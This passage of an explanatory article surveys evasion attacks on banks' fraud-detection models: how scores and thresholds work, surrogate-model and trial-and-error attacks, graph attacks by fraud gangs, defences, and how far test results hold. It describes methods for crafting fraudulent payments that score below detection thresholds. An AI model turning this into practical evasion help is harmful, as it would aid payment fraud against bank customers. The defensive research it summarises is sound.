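# Evasion attacks on deployed fraud-detection models: detection, containment and classification as security incidents

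## How banks score transactions for fraud, and what an evasion attack is

Payment fraud detection means finding the few customer payments that a criminal made or induced. Banks and payment companies mostly use machine-learning models for this, because there are too many payments for staff to read. A fraud model takes in the details of a transaction and returns a fraud score, a number for how likely the transaction is to be fraudulent. The model is part of a larger fraud system that also includes fixed rules, thresholds, extra checks on the customer and human reviewers. In an evasion attack, a criminal shapes fraudulent transactions so that they get low scores and go through, without changing the model itself.

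### From a raw payment to a decision

In an invented example, someone logged in as a bank's customer sends €2,500 to an account that the customer has never paid before. The bank receives a raw record of the transfer. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, used two real bank datasets in which the main fields were the amount, the time, the customer, the beneficiary's account number and country, the internet address and network of the connection, and a session identifier. Little in such a record marks it as fraud, because a payment of €2,500 is routine for some customers and very unusual for others.

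The bank therefore adds aggregated features, model inputs computed from several transactions. The feature sets of Carminati and colleagues include the number and sum of a customer's transfers over the past hour, day, week or month, the distance between the current amount and the customer's average, and a marker for a beneficiary or internet address that is new to the account. If the invented customer had sent €600 earlier in the week, the seven-day sum would now be €3,100 and the new-beneficiary marker would switch on. Card systems use similar features, such as the sum of all payments on a card in the same country within the last 24 hours (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022, *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*).

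Aggregated features also constrain an attacker. Someone who controls an account can submit only raw transactions, and the bank computes the aggregates from those transactions and the real customer's earlier activity.

The fraud model turns these inputs into a score, and the fraud system compares the score with one or more decision thresholds. Suppose the invented bank uses a scale from 0 to 1. It approves transfers below 0.2, demands a step-up check (an extra proof of identity or intent) between 0.2 and 0.6, holds transfers for a human reviewer between 0.6 and 0.9, and blocks anything higher. A transfer that scores 0.35 triggers a message to the customer's phone. An attacker who can lower that score to 0.19 avoids the check, even though the score is still well above zero.

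In the European Union the usual extra proof is strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent factors, such as a password and a registered phone. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, payment providers applied it to about 77% of electronic credit transfers by value. Fraud rates were higher among transfers with this authentication than among those without, probably because providers tend to require it for riskier or larger payments. Authentication can fail to stop fraud when the fraudster manipulates the payer, because a deceived customer can still prove their identity. Such cases made up about 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024.

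Nguyen and colleagues describe card fraud-detection systems with two stages. The first has about a hundred milliseconds to act while the payment is in progress, so it relies on simple rules and models that use mostly raw fields. It blocks sparingly to avoid annoying genuine customers. The second runs after the payment, uses aggregated features, and sends alerts to investigators, who can block the card to stop later payments but not the one that triggered the alert. Because there are few investigators, *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) treats the system's goal as raising a small, fixed number of alerts each day.

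### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Fraud is a tiny share of payments. The EBA and ECB count about 1.17 million fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, or 0.002% of all transfers, and about 17 million fraudulent card payments, or 0.015%. These figures cover only payments that went out, so fraud is probably a larger share of everything a fraud model scores, which includes attempts that banks blocked. Research datasets also contain a higher share of fraud. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of standard tests of how well financial models withstand attack, uses one card dataset with 0.17% fraud, a simulated one with 0.6% and an online-payment one with 3.5%.

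Because so few transactions are fraudulent, accuracy (the share of all transactions that the model classifies correctly) is a nearly useless measure. Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 daily transfers are fraudulent. The table uses invented numbers to compare a model that approves every transfer with one that tries to detect fraud, at two decision thresholds.

| | Transfers flagged | Frauds among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
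|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.90% |
| Higher threshold | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% | 99.82% |
| Lower threshold | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 80% | 99.06% |

Because fraud is rare, a model that catches none of it can have the best accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged transfers that are fraudulent, and the lower it is, the more of the reviewers' time goes to false alarms. Recall is the share of all frauds that the model flags. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision, so a bank has to choose a balance between the two.

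PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the trade-off over all thresholds in one number. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ranks transactions at random scores about the share of fraud in the data, here 0.001. Zeng and colleagues prefer it to accuracy for this reason. When Nguyen and colleagues added 13 aggregated features to the raw fields, the PR-AUC of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, rose from 0.163 to 0.219. Both scores are far better than chance, although they would be poor as accuracies.

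Precision depends heavily on how common fraud is. At the higher threshold, the model has 60% recall and raises false alarms on 0.14% of genuine transfers. If those rates held and fraud made up 1% of transfers, precision would be about 81%. At the 0.002% that European banks report for credit transfers, it would be under 1%, or more than a hundred false alarms for each fraud caught. A precision figure from a dataset with plenty of fraud is therefore a poor guide to a live system's precision unless it is corrected for the difference in fraud rates.

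### Labels that come late or never

All of these metrics require labels, which are confirmed records of whether each transaction was fraud. Labels aren't available when a transaction is scored. The time between a transaction and its label is called the label delay.

In card payments, a common label is the chargeback, in which the customer's bank returns the money after a dispute. Chargebacks arrive late because the cardholder must first notice the misuse and then file the dispute, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains. Investigators supply labels sooner, but only for the few alerts they have time to check. For all other transactions, the bank relies on customers to report fraud, and any fraud they don't report stays in the records as a genuine payment. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely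 read their statements.

In one real card system, Nguyen and colleagues measured the time from the first fraud on a card until the card was blocked. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day; most were blocked within a week to ten days. These figures include frauds that raised an alert. A fraud with a low score raises no alert, so its label has to come from the customer and is likely to take longer.

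Customers don't call the bank to confirm that a payment was genuine, so banks treat it as genuine once a fixed period has passed without a complaint, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes. The newest data are therefore always the least certain. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the interval between decision and label a "blind period" and estimates that, with operational delays added, confirming a suspected problem in a risk model can take six months or more.

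Banks learn even less about blocked transactions. If the bank stops a payment, no money moves, and no complaint or chargeback follows. Unless someone asks the customer, the bank may never learn whether the block was right. The decision to approve or block a payment therefore determines which outcomes can be observed, which machine-learning researchers call the selective labels problem, after the title of a 2017 paper cited in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026). As a result, a bank can misjudge its fraud model by missing both unreported fraud among the approved payments and genuine payments among the blocked ones.

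### Evasion and the attacks it resembles

The standard vocabulary for attacks on machine-learning models comes from a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Evasion happens at the deployment stage, when the model is in use. The attacker modifies the inputs so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. NIST classes this as an integrity violation because the model fails at its intended job, even though nobody has altered the model itself.

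| Attack | What the attacker does | An example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Shapes the inputs to a finished model | Fraudulent transfers that resemble the customer's own habits |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data from which the model learns | Planted payments that teach the next model to trust a pattern |
| Model theft (NIST: model extraction) | Works out the model's structure or parameters from its responses | Test payments that reveal how the model scores |
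| Tampering (NIST: model poisoning) | Changes the model itself | Altered parameters in a model from a supplier |

NIST uses "poisoning" for the corruption of both data and models. Here, "poisoning attack" means only the corruption of training data, because a bank has to look for corrupted data and corrupted models in different places. An intruder who breaks into a server and raises the decision threshold has carried out a conventional cyberattack, which falls outside NIST's taxonomy because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

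One attack can also lead to another. Model theft is often a step towards evasion, since an attacker who knows the model can plan better. If nobody reports a successful evasion, the bank may later train a new model on that payment, labelled as genuine. Deliberate poisoning is harder. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, argue that outsiders generally have no access to the training data, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly inject enough transactions to matter, given the huge number a payment system processes each day. They conclude that evasion is the more pressing threat to fraud detection. They do not test this argument, which is plausible for a large processor but weaker for a small one.

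### What the attacker knows

The danger of an evasion attack depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

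Carminati and colleagues apply this to banking by listing five things an attacker might know: the training data, how the bank computes its features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the victim's past transactions. Their white-box attacker knows all five, as a malicious insider might. The grey-box attacker knows how the bank computes its features and has one month of the victim's transactions, but lacks the training data, the algorithm and the parameters. The black-box attacker doesn't know the features either, and has only one month of the victim's transactions and some transaction data from elsewhere, such as an old leak from another institution. A fourth attacker knows nothing about the model but has the data the bank trained it on.

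Even the black-box attacker in this scheme has a month of the victim's transaction history. That came to about 18 transactions per victim in the study's data, enough for a rough picture of what looks normal on the account. Someone who has taken over an online bank account can usually read that history there. Keeping the model secret therefore hides only part of what an attacker would want to know. White-box tests are still worth running as a worst case.

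### Evasion and ordinary misses

A model with 60% recall misses 40 frauds in every 100 even when nobody is trying to fool it. It may miss one because the customer often makes large payments to new people, or because the scheme is too recent to be in the training data. NIST's taxonomy excludes ordinary errors like these. A missed fraud counts as evasion only if it was a crafted transaction, meaning that the attacker chose some of its details to get a low score.

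Although the line is clear in principle, it is hard to draw in practice because fraudsters have always tried to look like customers. Lunghi and colleagues count mimicry (imitating normal behaviour) as a simple form of adversarial attack, and it needs no mathematics. Sophistication is a poor test of whether something is an adversarial attack in other fields too. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation algorithms.

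Evasion therefore differs from a miss in the attacker's purpose, which no transaction record contains. A single approved fraud with a low score could be either. The bank can tell them apart only by finding a pattern across many transactions, and it has to do this while most of the labels are still missing.

### An invented case

Later sections return to this invented case. A bank handles 100,000 transfers a day. Over ten days, it approves 400 crafted transfers of €2,500 each, which an attacker sends from the accounts of 80 customers. That is an average of five transfers and €12,500 per customer. The gross loss is €1,000,000. The bank later recovers €300,000, leaving a net loss of €700,000. Nobody has altered the fraud model, but the bank does not know that when the first complaints come in.

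The crafted transfers would not stand out by amount or number. In the EBA and ECB figures for 2024, the average fraudulent credit transfer was €2,155, and the average transfer of any kind was €5,370. Forty crafted transfers a day are 0.04% of the bank's traffic.

Suppose this bank also has the 100 other frauds a day from the earlier table and runs its model at the higher threshold. During the attack, recall falls from 60% to 43% because the model now catches 60 of 140 frauds. Accuracy falls only from 99.82% to 99.78%. Precision stays at 30% because the model never flags the crafted transfers, so the investigators who review flagged transfers notice nothing unusual. Only recall changes much, and the bank cannot calculate it until the customers complain.

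## How crafted transactions get past the score

The attacker in the invented case had to find transfers that would take out money but score below the bank's decision threshold, without seeing how the bank computes the score. Researchers have tested two main ways to do this. An attacker can build an imitation of the fraud model and try transfers on it first, or submit real payments and learn from which ones go through.

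### The attacker's problem as a formula

Suppose an attacker controls one customer's account and plans n transfers, x₁ to xₙ, with amounts a₁ to aₙ. Let H be the customer's earlier transactions, A the bank's procedure for turning a raw transfer and the history before it into model inputs, f the fraud model, and τ the decision threshold. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

subject to f(A(xᵢ; H, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)) < τ for every transfer i, with every xᵢ feasible

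The first line is the money taken. The second line requires each transfer to score below the threshold after the bank combines it with the customer's history, and to be feasible, meaning the payment system would accept it as a valid record.

The second line includes the earlier crafted transfers because the bank judges each new transfer against a history that contains them. In the earlier example, five crafted transfers within a week would raise the customer's seven-day sum from €600 to €13,100. A model that treats unusually large sums as suspicious will therefore give later transfers higher scores, so an attacker has to choose between making larger transfers and getting more of them past the model.

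The score an attacker needs depends on what else they can do. An attacker who cannot complete the invented bank's step-up check needs a score below 0.2, but one who has tricked the customer into confirming payments only needs a score below 0.6 and so can choose from many more transfers.

Attackers choose the amounts and can often read H in the account they have taken over, but they usually don't know A, f or τ. They can estimate these with an imitation model or work by trial and error from the bank's responses.

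### Why methods built for images do badly here

Much of the research on evasion concerns images, and its methods do not carry over easily. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data, and only five of those studies concerned finance. The usual definition of an attack comes from image research. Given an input x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a new input x′ such that

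‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

x′ must differ from x by no more than a small amount ε, and the model must misclassify x′. This definition suits images because an attacker can change each pixel separately, and a slightly altered image looks the same to a person.

The first condition matters little to a fraudster. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen et al., 2025) points out that investigators look at only a few suspicious transactions, so a crafted transaction that passes the automatic check need not look natural to anyone. It also need not resemble an earlier fraud, because the fraudster cares only about its score and the money it brings in.

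The bigger obstacle is that a fraud model's inputs depend on one another. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe three kinds of limits on tabular data: some features cannot change, some values are invalid, and some features depend on others. Aggregated features have many such dependencies. A method adapted from image attacks might produce a count of one transfer in the past day, a one-day sum of €2,500 and a one-day average of €900. Each value is plausible by itself, but no transfer can produce all three, because the sum and average of a single transfer both equal its amount. Even when a suitable transfer exists, the attacker would have to work backwards through the bank's calculations to find it.

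Carminati and colleagues tested three image methods on the assumption that an insider could feed aggregated features straight into the bank's system. They used each method to alter frauds so that a neural network would misclassify them. The most successful method got 99.3% of the frauds past the neural network but only 16.1% past a random forest that the researchers had trained on the same data and features, and it made large changes to the features. The weakest method got 12% past the neural network and 9.3% past the random forest.

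Some failures of image methods have simpler causes, such as using the wrong decision threshold. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) tested three standard attack programs on a model that screens loan applications. The dataset held 1,000 applications, and the paper treated the 300 rejected ones as fraud. None of the programs succeeded at first, because each stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, and this model rejected anything above 0.192. With the correct threshold, all three succeeded every time.

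Many of the altered applications made no sense, however. With one program, 87% of the changed values were impossible, such as a value other than yes or no in a yes-or-no field. Cartella and colleagues then made the programs correct such values and leave alone the fields that an applicant cannot edit, and the success rate stayed at 100%. In one application, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

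A bank therefore learns very little when an unmodified attack tool fails against its fraud model. The 100% figure also can't be used to predict results for payments. A loan application is a single form, and the attacker could change most of its fields in this test, while a payment model also uses sums and averages over a history that the attacker did not create.

### Testing transfers on an imitation model

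An attacker who has some transaction data can train a surrogate model that imitates the bank's fraud model, then submit only the transactions that the surrogate classifies as legitimate. The attack works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Researchers call it transfer when a transaction crafted to get past one model also gets past another.

Carminati and colleagues published the founding study for bank payments in 2020. They used two datasets from the same banking group, one with about 549,000 transfers from 2012–13 and the other with 471,000 from 2014–15, each covering more than 50,000 customers. The data contained no known frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones, designed with the bank's experts, that made up about 1% of the total. Some imitated a thief who logs in from another device with stolen credentials, and others imitated malware that hijacks a payment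 on the customer's own device.

The researchers trained the target models on transfers from October 2014 to January 2015 and tested the attacks on the February data. The black-box attacker's surrogate was a random forest trained on the 2012–13 transfers, and it used different aggregated features from the targets.

The attack kept the beneficiary fixed, because the money has to reach an account that the attacker can use. The attacker could freely choose only the amount and the time. A program proposed various times for each transfer, since the time determines which earlier payments count towards the bank's totals for the hour, day, week or month. It combined each candidate with the victim's last month of transactions and had the surrogate score the result. It then dropped the candidates that the surrogate classed as fraud and submitted the rest.

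There were three scenarios, each with 1,600 planned frauds:

- 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 customers
- 10 transfers of €10,000 from each of 160 customers
- 5 transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 customers

The surrogate approved about 50% to 70% of the planned frauds, depending on the scenario. The target models then flagged the 1% of all transfers with the highest scores, the share the researchers estimated a bank's staff can review. At the invented bank, that would be 1,000 transfers a day, the same as at the lower threshold in the earlier table.

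The table gives the results for the black-box attacker. The last two columns give results for the three scenarios in order. The recall column shows the share of ordinary synthetic frauds each model caught when not under attack.

| Fraud model | Recall on ordinary synthetic frauds | Crafted transfers approved | Victims for whom the model caught at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 63%, 60%, 62% | 93%, 84%, 68% |
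| Neural network | 87% | 85%, 89%, 88% | 44%, 27%, 22% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 94% | 80%, 84%, 87% | 69%, 49%, 26% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) | 46% | 100%, 99%, 98% | 0%, 1%, 5% |
| Active learning (retrained on analysts' feedback) | 90% | 54%, 71%, 84% | 100%, 83%, 36% |
| Banksealer (in use at the bank) | 12% | 95%, 81%, 75% | 6%, 20%, 26% |

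The recall column helps show how much the attack added to each model's existing misses. Logistic regression approved nearly every crafted transfer, but it had already missed more than half of the ordinary frauds. Banksealer had missed 88% of the ordinary frauds, so the attack added little or nothing. The researchers had tuned the other models but kept the bank's own settings for Banksealer, which mostly treated foreign payments as suspicious. The attack made the most difference to the better models. The random forest missed about 4% of ordinary frauds and about 60% of the crafted ones. This comparison is rough because the ordinary frauds had different amounts and timings.

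The loss also depended on the model. In the first scenario, the attacker got about €650,000 past the random forest and €2.3 million past logistic regression. In the third scenario, the figures were €8.1 million and €16.2 million, respectively.

#### What more knowledge adds

Attackers with partial knowledge of the bank's system did not do clearly better than the black-box attacker, who got 60% to 63% of crafted transfers past the random forest. An attacker who had the bank's own training data got 57% to 59% past it, and one who knew how the bank computes its features but had only older data got 52% to 65%. A likely reason is that any reasonable surrogate learns roughly the same picture of what is unusual for a customer as the bank's model does. Keeping only the features or only the training data secret would have protected this bank very little.

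The white-box attacker, who has full knowledge, had a 100% evasion rate against all six models, and no victim's account produced an alert. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since the attacker tests each transfer on an exact copy of the bank's model and submits only those that pass. The amount of money that gets through matters more. Against the random forest, only 31% to 39% of the planned frauds were usable, and the white-box attacker took about a third as much as against logistic regression. In the third scenario, the white-box attacker took slightly less from the random forest than the black-box attacker did, €7.7 million against €8.1 million, but triggered no alerts.

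#### Approved transfers and undetected attacks

A bank can detect an attack even when most of its transactions evade the model. In the first scenario, the random forest approved 63% of the crafted transfers but caught at least one on 93% of the victims' accounts. A single alert can be enough for a bank to block an account and review its recent payments, so Carminati and colleagues considered the attack very risky for a real criminal. With only five planned transfers per customer, the random forest had fewer chances to catch one, and the share of accounts with at least one caught transfer fell to 68%.

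The alerts were also unevenly spread over the victims, so the model evidently protected some customers well and others hardly at all. Against the neural network in the first scenario, the attacker submitted an average of about 12 transfers per victim, and the model approved 85% of them. If it had caught the other 15% regardless of the account they came from, about 85% of victims would have had at least one alert, but only 44% did.

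If the invented bank's model had done as well as the random forest, the attacker would have had to submit about 645 transfers to get 400 through. The other 245 would have added about 25 flagged transfers a day to the bank's usual 200, many of them from the same customers. The invented case, in which the model flags nothing, is closer to the results for logistic regression or for an attacker with full knowledge, so it is severe but possible.

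#### Do attacks carry over between different models?

The best recent figure for transfer is 94%, much higher than the 16.1% above. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They attacked a logistic regression model by nudging every feature of each detected fraud in the direction that lowered its score. The model's recall fell from 92% to 56%, and larger nudges had no further effect. They then gave 36 of the altered frauds to a random forest, which misclassified 34 of them.

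That percentage covers only frauds that had already got past the first model. The reported recall implies that logistic regression caught about 90 frauds in the test data before the attack, so roughly 38% of these got past both models. Both models had also learned from the same data, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

A more serious problem is that the attack may not be possible with real payments. The publishers of the dataset had kept the time and amount but, to protect cardholders, replaced the other fields with 28 mathematical mixtures of them. Fok and colleagues changed these mixtures directly. In the one fraud shown in detail, each of the 28 moved up or down by 2.2 units, and the amount went from 19.73 to 17.53. A fraudster cannot set the mixtures directly, and there may be no card payment that would produce those values. The experiment shows that two quite different models can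 share weak spots, but it leaves out the constraint that makes the attack hard in practice, which is that the altered values must come from a real payment.

Cartella and colleagues also tested their attack on a live fraud-detection system, whose details they did not disclose. They used a surrogate to craft 44 transactions and submitted them. The live model gave 35 of them (80%) a lower score than the original fraud, but the system accepted only six (13.6%) without human review. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. Even so, the gap between 80% and 13.6% suggests that a surrogate can help an attacker lower a transaction's score without being accurate enough to predict when the transaction will cross the threshold.

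### Learning from approvals and declines

An attacker without data to train a surrogate model can still learn from the bank's responses. An approval means that a transaction scored below the threshold, and a decline usually means that it did not. Suppose a system approves a payment of €100 and declines an otherwise identical one of €5,100. The attacker could then repeatedly try the amount halfway between the highest approved payment and the lowest declined one. If nothing else changed, each try would halve the range, and ten tries would locate the limit to within about €5.

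An attacker learns more from more detailed responses. If the customer's screen shows which of the invented bank's four responses a transfer received, the attacker learns from each attempt which of four ranges the score fell into, rather than only whether it was above or below a single threshold.

Payments are nevertheless awkward to probe this way. With an image classifier, an attacker can send thousands of harmless queries and attack only once the method works. In card fraud, every test is a real fraudulent payment, so, as Lunghi and colleagues put it in the FRAUD-RLA study, there is no difference between a query and an attack. The attacker can lose the card if a payment is declined, and an approved payment becomes part of the history, which changes the next payment's score. The bank may also retrain its model before the attacker has learned to evade it.

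The attacker must therefore choose whether to use each attempt to discover what works or to repeat what has already worked. Machine-learning researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, is a natural method for such problems.

#### FRAUD-RLA

FRAUD-RLA is an experimental attack of this kind on card payments. It assumes a criminal who has many stolen cards but has not seen the cardholders' past transactions. Each transaction has three parts:

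- x_c, the features that the attacker controls, such as the amount
- x_k, features that the attacker knows but cannot change, such as details of the card
- x_u, features that the attacker does not know, such as sums over the cardholder's history

The program is given x_k and chooses x_c. The fraud system then combines all three parts and returns a decision f(x), which is 1 for a block and 0 for an approval. The program's reward is 1 − f(x), so it earns one point for each approved fraud. After each attempt, it adjusts the range of values from which it draws the next x_c. It tries to maximize its total reward over a fixed number of attempts, so early failures lower the total it can reach.

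Unlike the formula at the start of the section, this goal assigns the same reward to a payment of €1 as to one of €1,000. The results therefore measure how often frauds passed, but not how much money they would have brought in.

Lunghi and colleagues attacked a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejected transactions with extreme values. They compared FRAUD-RLA with simple mimicry, in which the attacker has a sample of genuine transactions and draws values that resemble them. FRAUD-RLA started without such a sample. The table shows selected results. Each percentage is the share of all attempts up to that point that the fraud system accepted, and the last column gives the result for the best of several forms of mimicry.

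| Data and attacker's position | Fraud model | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, all features controllable | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Same | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated payments, customer and terminal histories unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Same | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
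| Real card payments, a quarter of features fixed and half unknown | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Same | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The rows with unknown histories come closest to the position of someone with a stolen card. In those rows, the random forest resisted FRAUD-RLA well on the simulated payments. After 4,000 attempts, the attack was hardly more successful than in its first 300 and barely better than mimicry. The forest also missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attack gained little. The neural network had a similar recall on ordinary frauds, 81% against the forest's 82%, but it accepted almost everything FRAUD-RLA sent it. A bank that compared the two models only on ordinary frauds would have seen little reason to prefer either.

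On the real card payments, the attack did much better against the random forest. The payments come from the public dataset that Fok and colleagues used, which replaces the original fields with 28 mixtures of them. The researchers had to choose at random which features the attacker could control, so that result depends on control that no actual fraudster has.

FRAUD-RLA did not always outperform mimicry, which did better against the random forest on both datasets when the attacker controlled every feature. On one purely artificial dataset, mimicry succeeded every time and FRAUD-RLA about half the time.

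Several conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers balanced all the datasets between frauds and genuine transactions, although frauds are a tiny minority in practice. The attack received an immediate answer to every attempt, but in a two-stage card system a block can follow an approval hours or days later, so the attacker would learn from answers that might still change. The tests also left out categorical fields, such as merchant type, and any limit on how often an attacker can try. Lunghi and colleagues say the method is no immediate threat to a real system.

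#### Making each attempt less informative

A bank can defend against this route by making its responses harder to learn from. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, replace a single model with a group of smaller ones. Each small model uses a different set of features, chosen because they are useful and because small disturbances in them have little effect on the results. The researchers also add random noise to the training data. For every input, the system picks about a third of the small models at random and combines their answers. An attacker who sends the same input twice may therefore get different results, which makes the decision boundary harder to find.

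In testing, an attack that searches for the decision boundary along one feature direction after another succeeded every time against an ordinary model and in 32.49% of cases against the group of models. The attacker also needed more queries against the group in 78.08% of cases. Accuracy on normal inputs was 96.5% for the group and 94.2% for the ordinary model.

The careful selection of features lowered the attack's success rate more than the random choice of models did. Switching off only the random choice raised the rate by about three percentage points, to 35.63%, while removing the feature selection raised it to 51.45%. The random choice had a clearer effect on effort. Without it, the share of cases that needed extra queries fell from 78% to 66%.

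This is weak evidence for a payment system. The test data were 600 artificial points with ten features each, split evenly into two classes, and included no payments, customers or histories. Randomness also adds a risk, because a declined payment might pass on a second attempt. If a randomised system approves a crafted transaction 30% of the time, three independent tries give the attacker about a 66% chance of at least one approval. A bank using such a defence would also need to limit retries.

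### Models that read a sequence of payments

Some fraud models score a sequence of transactions instead of a single transaction with its aggregated features. This gives the bank more than one chance to detect a fraud, since a payment that looks normal today may look odd after the next few arrive. An attacker therefore has to consider the time until detection as well as the amount.

In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) studied this using about 3.2 million purchases made at an online shop between 2010 and 2012, keeping only the 6,405 customers with at least 30 purchases. Their surrogate was a neural network trained to reproduce normal runs of ten purchases, so a run it reproduces badly is probably unusual. They inserted artificial frauds into customers' histories, used the surrogate to adjust the details, and tested the results on a different fraud model trained on other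 data.

The researchers compared four strategies on randomly chosen customers. The detection-time column gives an average on a scale of up to ten purchases, where a higher number means the fraud lasted longer before the model detected it.

| Strategy | Frauds undetected | Detection time | Money taken per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 24.33% | 2.40 | €215 |
| Predict the customer's next amount and copy it | 36.00% | 3.55 | €245 |
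| Adjust for the latest detection | 92.84% | 9.21 | €2,532 |
| Adjust for the most money | 87.44% | 7.18 | €2,747 |

The two strategies that used the surrogate did far better than guessing or copying. Choosing between them involved a modest trade-off. Aiming for the most money brought in about 8% more per customer, but more of the frauds were discovered, and sooner.

Doytshman and colleagues mainly wanted to predict which customers a fraud model protects badly. They scored each customer based on how much money the simulated attacks could take from the account. An attacker who picked the most exposed customers took up to €3,602 from each, 31% more than from customers chosen at random. Exposed customers tended to make larger and more irregular purchases with longer gaps between them, which makes their normal behaviour harder to model. This fits the uneven protection in the results of Carminati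 and colleagues. A bank can compute such scores for its own customers and demand stronger checks or set lower thresholds for those its model protects worst.

The high success rates may not apply to all fraud models, because the ones attacked had never been trained on confirmed frauds and only flagged purchases that differed from normal ones. Such models are naturally weak against transactions that imitate normal behaviour. A bank's model that has also been trained on known frauds might detect other signs, such as a new beneficiary.

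### Coordinated accounts and graph models

A fraud model can also use the connections between accounts, represented as a graph. Each account is a node, and a link joins two accounts that have, for example, exchanged a payment or used the same device. A graph neural network scores each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. The connections could expose the invented attack even if each transfer looked harmless, because 80 unrelated customers might suddenly have started paying the same few accounts.

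The corresponding attack changes a node's surroundings. An outsider usually cannot alter the links between existing accounts but may be able to open new accounts and connect them to the fraudulent ones. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, state the problem as follows, where T is the set of fraudulent nodes that the gang wants to protect:

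minimise the number of nodes in T that the model still classifies as fraud

subject to |V_in| ≤ Δ and |E_in| ≤ η

Here V_in is the set of added nodes, E_in is the set of added links, and Δ and η are the largest numbers of each that the gang's resources allow. The earlier formula instead limited the score of each transfer. In banking, the gang's costs would include opening and running extra accounts without attracting suspicion.

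The MonTi attack designs all the added accounts and links together so that they suit one another. Earlier methods added accounts one at a time and gave each the same number of links. MonTi outperformed them on five real-world graphs and worked against models designed to find fraudsters who hide among honest users.

The graphs came from spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, so the results do not show how often the method would work on payments. The attacker in these tests also had access to the whole original graph and some of its labels. Much of that information is public on a review site. A criminal who has taken over a bank account can see that customer's payments but not the network around them, and would have to guess which connections the bank's model classifies as normal. The attack is probably more realistic for an insider, or for a gang that already controls many accounts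 at the same bank.

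## How far test results apply to real payment systems

Success rates in published tests range from a few per cent to 100%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the tests' rules. Some attacks produce records that no real payment could create, or change fields that no criminal controls. Even a realistic test doesn't show whether criminals would make the effort to carry out the attack.

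### One attack under different rules

FraudBench, by Zeng and colleagues, tests the same attack on the same model under different rules. It uses the three payment datasets introduced earlier and a fourth of 1.34 million loans from the Lending Club platform, 20% of them marked as defaults. In the loan test, the attacker is a borrower who adjusts an application. The models are a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two models and a logistic regression.

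The main attack, called CAPGD, is a white-box method. It uses the neural network's gradients, which show how the score responds to a small change in each input. In ten steps it pushes a record towards the wrong answer, moving each input by at most 0.1 on a standardised scale. For a numerical field, that is a tenth of a standard deviation. The rules are as follows:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack may change any input, and the result need not be a valid record.
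- **Filtered:** the researchers run the unconstrained attack and then discard the invalid records.
- **Repaired:** a program corrects the record after every step, so the attack continues from the corrected version.
- **Repaired and masked:** the attack may also change only the fields that a real attacker could influence.

On the loan data, the main repair uses the standard formula for a monthly instalment:

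instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

Here L is the amount of the loan, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount to $10,500 but doesn't change the instalment, the filter discards the record. The repair program instead changes the instalment to $348.75, so the attack can continue. On the payment data, the program mostly repairs categories, so that a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

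The table shows how many valid records changed the neural network's answer, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Filtered | Repaired | Repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
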